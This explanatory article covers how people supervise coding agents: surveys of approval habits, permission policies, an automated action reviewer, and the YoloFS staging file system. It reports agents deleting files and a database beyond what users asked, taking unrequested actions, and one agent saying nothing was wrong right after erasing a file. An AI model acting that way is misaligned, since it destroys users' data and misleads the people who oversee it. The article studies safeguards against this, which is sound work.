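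Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions with the same care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can't replace checking the actions, because a deleted file may leave no trace in the code.

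Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use explains little of it.

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Anthropic sees this as a different style of supervision, not a lack of it. That view is reasonable for slow, visible mistakes, but nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes effect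 at once, like the one at PocketOS. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those a model passed to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

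| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Seconds spent | Approved permanent deletion of an old timesheet, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 | 35% |
| Model decides which to pass on | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 | 36% |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 | 59% |

The rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because people chose "ask" for 81% of them and then approved two-thirds of the requests. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel safer, but the experiment did not test this. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

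Blocking is only a rough measure of protection here. Almost everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Still, people who had to approve or reject each action blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, though they had only 18 plain-language prompts to answer and no task besides supervising the agent.

### Automated review

A second model can also review actions in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The reviewing model blocks actions that seem risky, and Claude Code then looks for a safer method or asks the user. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers.

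Ambiguous requests, such as "Clean up my old files", are harder to review. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same feature on tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the scope or risk was not. The feature missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, though the paper probably tested an earlier version, since it cites Anthropic's earlier figures. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

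### What asking achieves

Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent asks for permission 10,000 times and 50 of the requests are dangerous. The user approves 95% of all requests without reading them, reads the other 5%, and refuses every dangerous one they read. On average, they stop 2.5 dangerous actions and let 47.5 through.

Now suppose the agent asks only before irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, Claude judged 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, the agent here would ask 80 times. Assume these 80 actions include 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and the user can undo the other ten.

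| When the agent asks | Prompts | Share read | Dangerous irreversible actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 10,000 | 5% | 38 |
| Before irreversible actions | 80 | 5% | 38 |
| Before irreversible actions | 80 | 17% | 33 |
| Before irreversible actions | 80 | 100% | 0 |

Cutting prompts saves time but doesn't prevent any irreversible harm if the user still reads only 5% of them. It does make careful reading practical, because a user who reads 5% of 10,000 prompts reads 500, over six times as many as if they read all 80 prompts in the second case. Half of those 80 would be for dangerous actions, so the user would also have more reason to pay attention.

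Even so, users might not read every prompt. The 17% in the table is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. The wording of the prompts probably matters as well as their number. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can reverse an action. The software also has to classify actions correctly. If it mistook four of the 40 dangerous irreversible actions for reversible ones, those four would go ahead without a prompt.

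### A file system built for agents

Asking users to confirm only irreversible actions works best if the computer can undo everything else. Zhong and colleagues concluded from their reports of misused files that neither users nor agents can reliably foresee what a command will do. For example, approving a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" runs whatever the script contains, even though the command looks routine. Agents can also fail to notice damage afterwards, and one reported no problems right after erasing a file.

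The researchers therefore built YoloFS, a file system for agents. (A file system is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files.)

1. YoloFS puts the agent's changes in a staging area. The agent sees the changed files, but the originals stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
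3. If the list reveals a mistake, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another method.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.
5. Some files are too sensitive for the agent to read freely. YoloFS asks the user when a command tries to open one, and the user can turn the answer into a lasting rule for that file or folder.

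With this system, the agent cleaning up old files could delete the tax records only in the staging area. It might notice them in the list and put them back, and if it didn't, the user could still reject the deletion.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a clean-up script also deleted a project's instructions and backup files. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight, including the clean-up task. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, for example when an installation script overwrote the project's settings.

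Those three sets of changes remained in the staging area, where a user could have rejected them. But no real users took part, and people who approve prompts out of habit may approve a list of changes the same way. With only 11 tasks, the true rate of self-correction could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. Each project also had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

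On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often either way. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, so YoloFS is not the only way to reduce prompts.

Ordinary version control, which programmers use to save successive versions of their work, gives less protection than YoloFS. It covers only selected files, and it usually keeps its history in a folder that the agent can also delete. But YoloFS stages changes only to files on the user's machine, so it could not have staged the deletion of PocketOS's database, which was on another company's servers.

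### What undo cannot recall

Undo restores an earlier state, so it works only on things the system still controls. If an agent posts a password online and then deletes the post, anyone who read it still knows the password. The owner can change the password, but a leaked medical record has no equivalent remedy. An agent can apologize for a mistaken message, but the recipient may already have read it. Refunding a mistaken payment depends on the recipient or a bank, and the money may arrive after the user has missed a rent payment.

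These actions need a control that works beforehand. The system can stop the agent from reading secrets it doesn't need, hold its messages in an outbox for a few minutes and cap its spending. A delay makes some actions reversible for a while, as Railway's delay on deletions now does, but it causes problems when a message or payment is urgent.

Even a deleted file may be recoverable only for a limited time. The owner of the tax records might not miss them until the next tax return is due, months after the computer has emptied its recycle bin. They could restore an old backup of the whole disk, if one still exists, but that would overwrite everything they have written since. With a record of what the agent deleted, they could restore just the tax records from the backup.
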